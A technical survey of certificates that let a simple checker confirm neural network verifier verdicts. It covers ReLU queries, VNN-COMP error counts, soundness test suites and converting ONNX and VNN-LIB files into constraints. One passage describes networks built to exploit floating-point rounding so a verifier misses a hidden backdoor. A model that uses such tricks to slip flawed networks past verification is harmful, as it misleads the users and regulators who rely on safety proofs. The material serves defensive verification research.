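# Checkable certificates for neural network verification results

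## What a verifier claims and what a certificate adds

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on every input in some region. The program that does the proving, called a verifier, takes a network and a property and decides whether any input in the region violates the property. Testing cannot establish that no input violates it, because the region usually contains infinitely many inputs and testing covers only those that somebody tried.

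The claim is also hard for outsiders to check, because most verifiers give no evidence for it. A certificate provides that evidence. It is a record of the verifier's reasoning that a separate, much simpler program can use to confirm the verdict. Some papers call it a "proof". Solvers for logical formulas commonly produce such records, but Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, counted only a handful of neural network verifiers that do.

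### Networks and properties

Most work on certificates concerns ReLU networks, which consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to get a number z, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, the neuron is active and outputs z unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. The last layer skips the ReLU. In a classifier, this layer has one output per class, and the class with the largest output is the network's answer. The network is linear except for the kink at z = 0 in each ReLU, and these kinks make verification hard.

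The property that researchers study most is robustness. A network that classifies an image x correctly is robust at x if no input within a small distance ε of x gets a different class. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measures distance by the largest change to any single coordinate, so ε = 0.01 allows all pixels to change at once, each by up to 0.01 in either direction. Each verdict covers one image, so claiming robustness on a hundred test images requires a hundred verdicts.

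Safety properties define their input region by what the inputs mean. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies 45 networks from an early prototype of the system, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Each network takes five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder (distance, angles and speeds) and outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Property 3, which requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

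### The query, and what SAT and UNSAT mean

Both kinds of property have the same form: for every input x that satisfies a condition P, the output f(x) satisfies a condition Q. A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. The query consists of the network and the negated property, written as constraints, and any solution to it is a counterexample. The verdict SAT (satisfiable) means that a solution exists and the property fails. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that no solution exists and the property holds, which often confuses newcomers because the name sounds negative.

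For robustness with ten classes, the negated property is that one or more of the nine other classes score at least as high as the correct one. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, follows the same convention. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's specifications as definitions of counterexamples. Users often have to negate the property themselves because, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, the standard query language, VNN-LIB, cannot express "for all". If they negate it incorrectly, the verifier gives a correct verdict on a property they did not mean to check.

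Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, use a toy network that is small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLU neurons in a chain. Writing b for what goes into a neuron and f for what comes out:

- b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and f₁ = ReLU(b₁)
- b₂ = −2f₁ and f₂ = ReLU(b₂)
- the network's output is y = f₂

Suppose we want to verify that y stays outside the interval from 0.25 to 0.5 whenever x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. The query is then whether any input in those ranges gives 0.25 ≤ y ≤ 0.5.

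### How a verifier reaches its verdict

A linear program is a set of linear equations and inequalities over real-valued variables, usually with a quantity to maximize, though verification can mostly ignore that quantity. Simplex, the best-known algorithm for linear programs, either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or shows that none exist. A query is a linear program plus one ReLU constraint per neuron, and Simplex can't handle the ReLU constraints. Without them, the toy query is easy to solve. For example, x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 0.25 satisfy every linear constraint, even though b₁ = 1 and a ReLU would therefore give f₁ = 1.

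The verifier handles this with a case split. It divides the query into two subqueries, one in which a chosen neuron is active and one in which it is inactive, so that the neuron's behavior is linear in each. In the toy query, if the first neuron is inactive, then x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because x₁ is at least 2 and x₂ is at most 1. That subquery is a leaf, because its linear constraints have no solution and it needs no further splitting. If the first neuron is active, the linear constraints still have solutions, so the verifier also splits on the second neuron. If that neuron is inactive, y = 0, which is below the required 0.25. If it is active, b₂ must be at least 0, but b₂ = −2f₁ and f₁ is at least 1. None of the three leaves has a solution, so the query is UNSAT.

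In the worst case, verifying a network with n neurons takes 2ⁿ subqueries, or 2³⁰⁰ for an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues proved that this verification problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every query. They also found that in practice the search can ignore many of the neurons.

One reason for this is that a verifier can often determine whether a neuron is active or inactive before splitting on it, using little computation. Bound propagation pushes intervals, or linear inequalities, through the network layer by layer. In the toy network, b₁ must lie between 1 and 4, so the first neuron is always active. Then b₂ lies between −8 and −2, so the second is always inactive and y is always 0. The query is therefore UNSAT, and the verifier can show this without splitting. In larger networks, bounds rarely fix every neuron this way. Where a neuron's input could have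 either sign, the verifier replaces the ReLU with a relaxation, a few linear inequalities that hold for all its possible values. The resulting bounds are valid but loose. If the property is that some output stays above zero, a lower bound of 0.3 proves it, but a lower bound of −0.3 is inconclusive because the output's true minimum may be higher.

Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier starts with a bound that is quick to compute. If that bound doesn't settle the query, the verifier splits on a neuron and computes tighter bounds for both halves. It repeats this until bounds have ruled out every subquery or it finds a violating input. The search has the same tree shape as before, but with a different method at the leaves.

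Verifiers fall into three main families, though the borders between them are not sharp.

- *Simplex with case splits.* The main example is Marabou, which began as a reimplementation of Reluplex.
- *Bound propagation with branch and bound.* The α,β-CROWN verifier and NeuralSAT came first and second at VNN-COMP 2025. NeuralSAT also borrows clause learning from logic solvers, as *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes: it remembers combinations of neuron phases that led to a dead end and does not try them again.
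- *Abstract interpretation.* Tools such as PyRAT, third in the same competition, enclose all the values a layer could take in a simple geometric shape and carry that shape through the network.

The Simplex and bound propagation families overlap considerably. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou runs a bound propagation analysis by default each time its search reaches a new state. The families still matter for certificates, because the method used at a leaf of the search determines the form of the evidence. A linear program with no solution yields a list of multipliers (a Farkas vector) that exposes the contradiction, while bound propagation yields a long chain of relaxed inequalities. The first certificates came from the Simplex family, but users have reason to prefer bound propagation for its speed. Wang and colleagues reported that their method made branch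 and bound up to a thousand times faster than versions that solve a linear program at each step.

### The asymmetry between the two verdicts

A SAT verdict comes with the violating input, so anybody can check it by running the network on that input, however buggy the verifier was. An UNSAT verdict is a claim about every input in the region, so there is no single input that could be run to confirm it. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer write in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that "unsat has no evidence".

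Kaulen and colleagues explain that the competition's organizers generally do not know the right answer to a problem beforehand. When two tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the tool that claims a violation. The organizers feed its counterexample to a standard program for running networks, ignore the output the tool reported, and count the claim as correct if and only if the input violates the property. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. This rule is sensible, and probably the only workable one without certificates, but it lets an UNSAT verdict stand until another tool finds a counterexample. If a violating input exists and every tool misses it, the tools that report UNSAT still earn 10 points each.

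This asymmetry matters because verifiers have returned wrong UNSAT verdicts, due to programming errors and floating-point rounding. It is also awkward for users, who hope for an UNSAT verdict to justify using a network in, for example, an aircraft.

### Checking the result instead of the verifier

Proving the verifier itself correct would be better than checking a certificate for each verdict, because one proof would cover every verdict the tool gives, but the size and variety of the code make this difficult. Duong and colleagues put verification tools at more than 20,000 lines. Wu and colleagues describe Marabou as having a preprocessor that rewrites the query, a search procedure with its own Simplex engine, seven bound analyses, machinery for parallel runs, and an optional link to Gurobi, a commercial optimizer. A correctness proof would have to cover every part in use, including the outside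 ones, and would need repair whenever the developers changed something. Developers change their tools often; the α,β-CROWN team, for example, entered the 2025 competition with a new method for tightening bounds during branch and bound. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) judge the direct verification of a mature verifier "close to infeasible".

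Certificates get around this by relying instead on a second program, the checker, which reads a query and a certificate and either accepts or rejects. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) says the idea works only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and there are strong guarantees that the checker's code is correct. Such guarantees are realistic only because the checker is so much simpler.

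The toy query shows why the checker can be simple. Its certificate would record the two splits and, for each of the three leaves, which constraints contradict each other. The checker confirms that each split covers both the active and the inactive case, then does a little arithmetic at each leaf. It doesn't have to search or choose which neuron to split on. Most of a verifier's code exists to make good choices quickly, but the checker needs none of that code because a bad choice makes a certificate longer, never wrong. For ACAS Xu, Isac and colleagues found that checking a certificate usually took considerably less time than solving the query. This isn't guaranteed in general, because the search tree, and the certificate with it, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

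An accepted certificate confirms the verifier's verdict on one query, even if the verifier has bugs. If a certificate is rejected, the property may still hold, because the certificate may contain a flawed step even though the verdict is correct.

A user must still trust everything that has to be correct for an accepted certificate to imply that the claim is true. This trusted base includes the checker, the arithmetic it uses, and the code that reads the query. Its size varies a lot between checkers. For example, a checker that calls an optimization solver to redo the leaves adds that solver to the trusted base. *PICID* relies on an existing checker, Carcara, which nobody has formally verified. Isac and colleagues nevertheless argue that Carcara deserves more trust than most verifiers, because it has far less code than their own tool and calculates with exact fractions, without rounding. They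 also acknowledge that their certificates don't cover preprocessing, in which the verifier simplifies the query before the search begins. A mistake there could produce a valid certificate for a different query from the one the user asked.

Work on a certified claim begins well before the checker runs. Somebody has to fix the statement, from the network file to the exact constraints that the checker will read. The verifier then has to produce the evidence by a method that suits its type, and write it in a format that determines how many independent checkers can read it. After the check, somebody has to measure the certificate's size and checking time, because a certificate that is too large to store or too slow to check is of little use. They then have to audit what is still taken on trust, including the gap between the network in the query and the one that runs on a device. A customer or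 a regulator can sensibly decide what evidence to demand for a robustness claim only after these steps.

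## Wrong answers from verifiers, and which ones a certificate exposes

Most known wrong UNSAT verdicts were discovered because the network's builder already knew the answer, or because a competing tool found a counterexample.

### A network built to fool a verifier

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) set out to make MIPVerify return wrong verdicts. MIPVerify turns a query into a mixed-integer linear program, which here is a linear program with extra variables that must be 0 or 1 to record whether a ReLU is inactive or active. The method is complete in theory, meaning that with enough time it settles every query correctly, but its optimizer uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In the usual 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0 instead of 1. If a network combines very large and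 very small values, a verifier can lose a term that decides the classification.

Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors to build networks whose actual robustness was very different from what the verifier computed. They also showed that an attacker could use these errors to hide a backdoor in any network. A particular input pattern then switches the network's behavior, and the verifier does not detect the backdoor. Adding a very small perturbation to the weights defeats this attack, but they conjectured that other numerical attacks exist.

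These networks were designed to cause the error, so we can't use them to estimate how often verifiers are wrong about ordinary networks. They matter most when the supplier of a network benefits from the verdict. A vendor who has to show a customer an UNSAT verdict could, in principle, design the network so that the verifier wrongly returns one.

### What the competition counts

The VNN-COMP organizers publish the number of incorrect results for each tool. These counts combine UNSAT verdicts that another tool refuted with SAT verdicts whose counterexample was missing or invalid, and only the refuted UNSAT verdicts are false claims of safety.

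In 2025, the organizers first checked counterexamples with no tolerance. Kaulen and colleagues report 62 incorrect results in the main track under that rule: 55 from a tool called SobolBox, 5 from NeuralSAT and 2 from CORA. When the organizers recounted and also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to 0.000001, the total rose to 495. Each tool's increase equals the drop in its credited UNSAT verdicts (382 for SobolBox and 51 for four other tools together), so the 433 additional errors appear to be UNSAT verdicts contradicted by counterexamples that were accepted only with the tolerance.

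It isn't clear how many of those 433 verdicts were really wrong. The organizers had good reason to allow a tolerance, since they had seen the same counterexample produce different outputs on different hardware. But Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a query with no solution can gain one when its constraints are relaxed, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For 2026 the organizers therefore let a counterexample overturn an UNSAT verdict only if it met the original constraints exactly.

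In 2026, tools produced 1,135 incorrect results in the main track, 955 of them from one new tool, Agate. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. The detailed results fit this explanation. On a benchmark of networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components, Agate received 17 penalties, and the other tools found 17 violations. Many of Agate's errors were probably correct SAT verdicts with corrupted counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results, nnenum had 58, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had 1. The published totals don't separate false UNSAT verdicts from bad counterexamples, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate for UNSAT verdicts.

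They also leave out any false UNSAT verdict that no other tool refuted. SobolBox could produce such verdicts because it doesn't attempt a proof. It samples inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs it can find, and reports UNSAT if the range between them contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound" (a sound verifier never reports UNSAT when a violation exists). On a 2026 benchmark about image-generating networks, SobolBox answered all 21 queries. The organizers marked two answers incorrect, which was enough to push its score below zero, but they also credited it with nine UNSAT verdicts. No other tool got credit for more than eight.

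The choice of test cases affects how many wrong answers a benchmark can expose. The α,β-CROWN team built a benchmark of 200 queries on vision transformers and removed the images for which a standard attack had found a violation. The team warns that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. In its CIFAR-100 image benchmark, the team kept violations in about 18% of the queries, partly to catch wrong UNSAT verdicts.

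A clean record in the competition is thus encouraging but limited evidence that a verifier's answers are correct. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, is an extreme case. A team at Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It got credit for 1,947 UNSAT verdicts in the main track and had no incorrect results, but the organizers could establish only that nobody had refuted those verdicts.

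### Test suites with known answers

A test suite avoids this problem if its designers know the correct verdict before any verifier runs. For wrong UNSAT verdicts, the useful queries have a violation that is hard to find.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025) built such queries for *SoundnessBench*. They trained networks to contain planted counterexamples and hid these from the usual attacks, such as projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that most favors a wrong class. Each such query has a known violation, so an UNSAT verdict is wrong even if no tool can find the violation. The suite exposed bugs in leading verifiers, as well as bugs that the researchers had inserted as a test. The 2026 competition included a version with 60 queries, some with planted counterexamples, on two small networks.

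SAT ReLU, another benchmark in the competition, gets its answers from logical formulas. Ladner and colleagues describe how Edoardo Manino generated 100 random formulas with between 2 and 100 true-or-false variables. Only half of the formulas have an assignment that makes them true. Each formula becomes a ReLU network with one input per variable, ranging from 0 to 1. For inputs of zeros and ones, the first output reaches 1 exactly when the formula is true. The second output is positive whenever an input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The query asks for an input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so it has a solution if and only if some assignment makes the formula true.

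*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, May 2026) took the opposite approach and generated queries for which UNSAT is the right answer. One of its constructions uses pairs of neurons whose inputs are z₁ = w·x + b₁ and z₂ = −w·x + b₂. The terms in x cancel, so z₁ + z₂ is always b₁ + b₂. If that sum is 2γ for some positive γ, at least one of the two neurons must output γ or more. The network takes the larger output from each pair and uses the smallest of these as the score for the correct class. That score is always positive and every other class scores 0, so no input can change the classification. The proof takes a few lines, but a verifier that relaxes each neuron separately cannot rule out both outputs being 0 at once. PyRAT solved all 14 queries of this type, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2.

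The researchers ran five verifiers on 225 robust queries of various types. As none of the queries has a violation, the only possible wrong verdict is a false SAT, and several tools returned some. Many of these errors were due to numerical tolerances. For one group of queries, the researchers computed the exact distance to the nearest violation and then set the allowed perturbation to 99.9% of it. A number of tools reported violations anyway. (The exact distance comes from a mixed-integer optimizer, so these labels also depend on that optimizer's accuracy, unlike those for the paired neurons.)

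The false UNSAT verdicts appeared in a separate test, where the researchers set the perturbation slightly larger than the exact distance so that a violation had to exist. One popular verifier returned UNSAT on some of these queries because of a bug in how it handled properties containing "or". The bug was serious because negated robustness properties usually have that form. The developers have since fixed it.

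### Sorting the errors by cause

Requiring certificates exposes an error if the verifier can't produce a certificate that the checker will accept. This depends on where in the process the error occurs.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Does a certificate expose it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The search drops a branch | Yes | The checker requires a refutation for both halves of every split |
| The verifier infers UNSAT from samples | Yes | Samples don't refute anything, so there is no proof to record |
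| The linear solver makes a rounding error | Yes, if the checker computes exactly or rounds safely | The false contradiction disappears when the checker recomputes it |
| The verifier alters the query before the search | Only if the checker starts from the original query | Otherwise the checker confirms a result about the altered query |
| Verifier and checker misread the network file in the same way | No | Both work on the same wrong network |
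| The deployed program computes differently from the model | No | The proof is about the model |
| The property doesn't say what the user meant | No | The proof answers the question as written |

The toy network from the previous section can illustrate a dropped branch. Suppose we query whether y can lie between 0 and 0.5. The answer is SAT, since y is always 0. All the solutions lie in the branch where the first neuron is active and the second inactive, so a verifier that drops this branch will report UNSAT. Its certificate would lack one half of a split, so the checker would reject it. The verifier couldn't add a valid refutation of that branch, because the branch has solutions.

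Whether a certificate exposes a rounding error depends on the checker's arithmetic. Suppose a leaf requires x ≤ 0.3 and x ≥ 0.1 + 0.2, which x = 0.3 satisfies. In 64-bit floating point, 0.1 + 0.2 is 0.30000000000000004, so a solver with no tolerance would report a contradiction. A checker that uses fractions computes both limits as 3/10 and rejects the step. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up is also safe, because the checker's errors can then only make a contradiction harder to establish. A checker that uses ordinary floating point could repeat the solver's mistake and accept the step.

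A certificate may or may not expose the bug with "or". If the certificate has to refute every alternative in the user's query, a checker will detect that one is missing. But if the faulty code splits up the property before the certificate begins, and the checker reads only the result of that split, it will miss the error.

Misread files are a realistic concern because ONNX, the standard format for storing networks, has no formal definition of what its operations mean. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence, with no mathematical specification. For other operations, it refers readers to outside software such as PyTorch. If the programmers of the verifier and the checker interpret such a description differently, the checker may catch the mistake. But if both programs load the file through the same library,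 they will share any misreading.

Proofs usually treat the network as a function on real numbers, but devices compute with rounding, so the deployed program can differ from the model that was verified. Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited this gap in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. Some counterexamples in VNN-COMP worked on one machine and failed on another, which suggests that the gap also affects queries not designed to exploit it. Exact arithmetic in the checker doesn't help here, because it makes the proof about the real-number model more reliable but doesn't change how the device rounds.

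A user who specifies the wrong property can still get a valid certificate for it. This mistake is easy to make with ACAS Xu, because its networks choose the lowest output, while most classifiers choose the highest. Reading the query may not reveal the mistake, since even a simple robustness property for an image can take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, according to Cordeiro and colleagues.

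### Testing the tool or certifying the result

Test suites and certificates catch different errors. A suite finds faults in a tool, and fixing a fault improves every later verdict. Suites can also expose false SAT verdicts and, as the bug with "or" shows, mistakes in code that a certificate might not cover. They can reveal a misread network file too, provided the designers derived the correct answer without using the verifier's file reader, as in SAT ReLU, where the answer comes from the original formula.

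But passing a suite is weak evidence that a verifier will answer the next query correctly. Only the 50 SAT ReLU formulas with a solution can reveal a false UNSAT verdict. If a verifier wrongly reported UNSAT on a random 1% of such formulas, it would still pass all 50 about 60% of the time. Real bugs aren't random, and many depend on features that a synthetic suite may lack, such as an unusual type of layer. Developers can also tune their tools to a public suite.

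A certificate doesn't improve the verifier, but it applies to the user's own query, so its value as evidence doesn't depend on how representative the verifier's tests were. For a single claim, such as the safety of one ACAS Xu network, an accepted certificate is much stronger evidence than the verifier's record on other networks, as long as the checker is sound and the query correctly expresses the claim.

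Test suites with known answers remain useful even with certificates, because they can test the verifier and checker together. A query with a planted counterexample has no valid UNSAT certificate, so if the checker accepts one, there is an error in the checker or in the code that reads the network and the property.

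## Fixing the statement: from the network file to the constraints

An accepted certificate proves something about a network only if the constraints it refutes describe that network. These constraints usually come from an ONNX file, which holds the network, and a VNN-LIB file, which holds the property. Software converts the files into equations, variable bounds and ReLU constraints, and the checker may never read the originals. If the conversion is wrong, the certificate can still be valid for the converted constraints.

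Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, describe the queries that their checker for Marabou's certificates reads. Each query has four parts: a table of coefficients for the linear equations (the tableau), a list of lower bounds, a list of upper bounds, and the ReLU constraints. Their example network has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

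- z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and f₁ = ReLU(z₁)
- z₂ = x₂ − x₁ and f₂ = ReLU(z₂)
- the output is y = 2f₂ − f₁

### Turning the network into equations

The ONNX specification defines a computation graph, data types and a set of built-in operators. Each node of the graph is an operation, such as matrix multiplication or ReLU, and the nodes pass arrays of numbers to each other. An ONNX file also contains the network's weights and specifies which version of the operator set it uses.

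The weights are usually 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two, so a converter can read it as an exact fraction. For example, the 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is 13421773/134217728, which is slightly more than a tenth. A converter that prints this weight as "0.1" and reads it back as 1/10 changes the network slightly, and a checker with exact arithmetic will then confirm a result about a different function.

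Every weighted sum becomes an equation with all its terms on one side, such as 2x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0. The right-hand side is always 0 in this format. The example has no biases (the constants that neurons add to their sums). One way to include a bias is to make it the coefficient of an extra variable whose lower and upper bounds are both 1.

Each ReLU also gets an auxiliary variable, a = f − z, which can never be negative. It is 0 if the neuron is active and −z if it is inactive. The verifier can then express a case split by changing bounds alone: setting a to 0 forces f = z, and setting f to 0 makes the neuron inactive. In the earlier format of Isac and colleagues, the active case added a new equation instead, so the tableau for their toy network grew from three rows to five after two splits. With the auxiliary variables, the tableau stays the same throughout the certificate. The example network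 has nine variables and five equations:

- 2x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0
- x₂ − x₁ − z₂ = 0
- 2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0
- f₁ − z₁ − a₁ = 0
- f₂ − z₂ − a₂ = 0

Image networks take more work to convert. Each output of a convolution is a weighted sum of a small patch of the input, with the same weights for every patch, so each output still has its own equation. But the converter must also handle the edges of the input correctly. Suppose a layer has three inputs, the two weights 1 and 2, and three outputs. The layer must add a zero at one end of the input. With the zero at the end, the outputs are x₁ + 2x₂, x₂ + 2x₃ and x₃. With the zero at the start, they are 2x₁, x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂ + 2x₃. Both versions have the right number of outputs, so checking array sizes won't show whether the converter put the zero at the wrong end.

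Batch normalization rescales each value using an average μ and a variance σ² from training. After training, it computes γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β, where everything except x is constant. This is linear in x, so the converter can merge it into the weights of a neighboring linear layer. However, the square root is usually irrational, so the merged weights usually can't be written as exact fractions. Either the network has to be redefined to use the rounded weights, or the constraints have to allow for the rounding. The merge also fails if the network is exported in training mode, because the layer then computes μ and σ² from its current inputs.

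Errors can enter even before the ONNX file exists. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) notes that some export tools record only the operations a model executed in one run, so the file can lack a branch that the run didn't take. It also lists wrong padding, wrong axis order and confusion between training and evaluation mode among the ordinary bugs that leave a file usable but change what it computes. Loading the file offers little protection. According to ONNX's security documentation, loading doesn't run the format's own model checker, and even a validated model may contain nodes that break the specification.

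### Turning the property into queries

A VNN-LIB file is a list of assertions about a network's inputs and outputs. If an assertion limits a single variable, the converter copies the limit into the list of bounds. An assertion that compares two outputs, such as Y₁ ≥ Y₀, needs a new variable d, the equation d = Y₁ − Y₀, and the bound d ≥ 0.

"Or" is harder to handle, because a list of equations and bounds can only express "and". Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, a page from the manual of a specification language, explains that verifiers often don't support "or", so users may have to split one property into many queries. Robustness with ten classes needs nine queries, one for each wrong class, and the property holds only if all nine are UNSAT. If the property also covers two separate input regions, there are 18 queries. If the converter omits one, valid certificates for the other 17 don't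 prove the property, so somebody has to check the list of queries against the original property.

Vehicle automates this work. The user writes the property with "for all", and Vehicle's compiler produces the queries and works out the overall verdict from the answers. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) compares Vehicle to languages such as Dafny, which do the same for ordinary software. A compiler avoids many manual mistakes, but it also becomes part of the trusted base unless somebody proves it correct.

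Even if the compiler is correct, the property has to be in the right units. Komendantskaya gives the example of a network that controls a car's braking. The safety condition is about the actual distance and speed, but the network receives numbers scaled to between −1 and 1. If speeds from 0 to 200 km/h are scaled this way, "at most 50 km/h" becomes "at most −0.5", and a query with "at most 0.5" instead covers speeds up to 150 km/h. The certificate covers only the network's property on scaled numbers, so a separate proof has to show that this property, combined with the scaling of inputs and outputs, gives the property in physical units.

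Different tools may also read the same property file differently. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.0 of the language never had a formal syntax and that verifiers have implemented incompatible variants of it. Version 1.0 also allowed only one network per query. To compare two networks, users had to merge their files and verify the merged file, which nobody would deploy.

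### A valid certificate for the wrong query

The bounds on hidden variables deserve particular suspicion. In the format of Desmartin and colleagues, the property supplies the bounds on x₁, x₂ and y, but software computes all the others before the certificate begins, by propagating the input bounds through the network. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then z₁ lies between 0 and 3, z₂ between −1 and 1, and f₂ between 0 and 1. The checker takes these computed bounds as given, and its soundness theorem assumes them.

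Suppose we want to know whether y can lie between 1 and 2. For the input (0, 1), both z₁ and z₂ are 1, so y = 2 − 1 = 1 and the right verdict is SAT. Now suppose a bug makes the software record an upper bound of 0.4 for z₂ instead of 1, and therefore also f₂ ≤ 0.4. The third equation is 2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0. Since f₂ is at most 0.4, f₁ is at least 0 and y is at least 1, the left-hand side is at most 0.8 − 0 − 1 = −0.2. It can't equal 0, so the constraints have no solution.

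The certificate is a single leaf that selects the third equation, with no case splits. The checker computes the sum, gets a negative number and accepts. Neither exact arithmetic nor a formal proof of the checker prevents this, because the reasoning is correct. No values satisfy all the constraints in the query, but the false bound has excluded every input for which x₂ − x₁ exceeds 0.4. These inputs make up 18% of the input region and include the violation.

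An error in the other direction, such as recording z₂ ≤ 5, would at worst stop the verifier from finding a proof, because every real behavior of the network would still satisfy the constraints. A converter may therefore loosen the constraints but must never tighten them. For example, if the query needs a strict inequality such as y > 0 and the format only allows y ≥ 0, the converter can use y ≥ 0. Every solution to the original query also satisfies the looser version, so an UNSAT verdict on the looser version applies to the original too.

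The toy query of Isac and colleagues, which the first section used in a simplified form, shows how easily false bounds go unnoticed. They add several bounds as explicit assumptions, including that b₁, the input to the first neuron, is at most 0.5. But b₁ = x₁ − x₂ is at least 1 for every input in the region. With that assumption, the constraints have no solution, whatever the property's condition on y. A checker would even accept a certificate that y can't be 0, although this network always outputs 0 in that region. Their UNSAT verdict is nevertheless correct, and the example still works as an explanation of the method.

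### Preprocessing outside the certificate

A false bound would most likely come from preprocessing. Besides tightening bounds, a preprocessor can fix the phase of neurons that must be active or inactive and remove unneeded variables. Isac and colleagues ran Marabou's preprocessor before certificate production started and did not certify its steps. They do require the checker to confirm that the constraints at the root of the certificate match the initial query, but this protects the user only if "initial query" means the query before preprocessing.

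Preprocessing alone sometimes settles a query. The original example of Desmartin and colleagues asks whether y can lie between 4 and 5. Since f₂ is at most 1 and f₁ is at least 0, y is at most 2, so bound propagation rules this out. When they ran Marabou on benchmarks for vehicle collision avoidance and robot navigation, it produced certificates for 293 and 213 queries respectively, but none for some others that preprocessing had already found to be UNSAT. For those queries, which are presumably among the easiest, the user has to trust the verifier without a certificate. An organization that requires a certificate for every claim would have to turn preprocessing off, if the tool allows it, or make preprocessing produce certificates too.

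### Remedies

Certifying the initial bounds looks like the easiest gap to close. The correct bound z₂ ≤ 1 follows from z₂ = x₂ − x₁, x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≥ 0, and a certificate could record this derivation. The bound f₂ ≤ 1 then follows from a fixed rule about ReLUs. Isac and colleagues already certify bounds of both kinds when Marabou finds them during the search, so the same method could certify the initial ones. The checker could also recompute the bounds in one exact pass through the network. It would find that z₂ can reach 1 and reject the bound of 0.4. However, it would also reject correct bounds that the verifier obtained by a stronger method, unless the certificate justified them separately.

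**Rebuilding the constraints.** A checker that reads the ONNX and VNN-LIB files can construct the equations itself, which exposes a dropped bias or a lost query. This enlarges the trusted base, since the checker now includes a file reader. Parts of such a reader have existed for years. *CAMUS* (2019) describes ONNX2SMT, which converts ONNX files with common operations, including two-dimensional convolution, into formulas for logic solvers. *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq* (2023) cites a converter from ONNX to the theorem prover Coq by Gummersbach, whose title describes it as verified. TorchLean, by George and colleagues, checks certificates against the same graph it uses to run the network. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their soundness proof to Vehicle specifications through a certified compiler.

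An easier safeguard is to record which files the claim is about. *Vehicle* (2022) stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the ONNX file. The hash changes if the file does, so nobody can swap or retrain the network unnoticed, but two programs can still interpret the same file differently.

If two converters written by different programmers produce the same constraints, apart from the order and names of the variables, a coding slip in one of them is unlikely to have affected the result. This comparison is already practical for property files, because the Python package *vnnlib* is meant to accept everything that VNN-COMP's example parser accepted and returns its results in the same form. Agreement between the two parsers is weaker evidence when a file is ambiguous, because *vnnlib*'s developers modeled it on the older parser and may have copied that parser's interpretation.

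**Formal semantics.** Two parsers can disagree without either being wrong if nobody has defined what the file means. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a formal grammar and semantics, which VNN-LIB had lacked, along with parsers in C++, Python, Julia and the theorem prover Agda. Shared parsers should end the incompatible variants of the format, but any parsing error would then affect both the verifier and the checker.

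Roy and colleagues define a query as satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes every assertion true when the networks compute the outputs. They also require every variable to have a type. The type "real" explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers, a permission version 1.0 didn't state. The type system rejects a network whose inputs have the wrong shape, but the standard matches declared inputs to those in the ONNX file by their order. If a new export swaps two inputs of the same type and shape, the old query will constrain the wrong ones without raising an error.

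The definition also depends on what the network computes, and ONNX still has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any network format must supply, including its number types and the mathematical function that each model represents, and call this list a "network theory". This makes VNN-LIB precise only if someone defines ONNX equally precisely. A certified claim should therefore state the ONNX version as well as the VNN-LIB version, which people sometimes omit.

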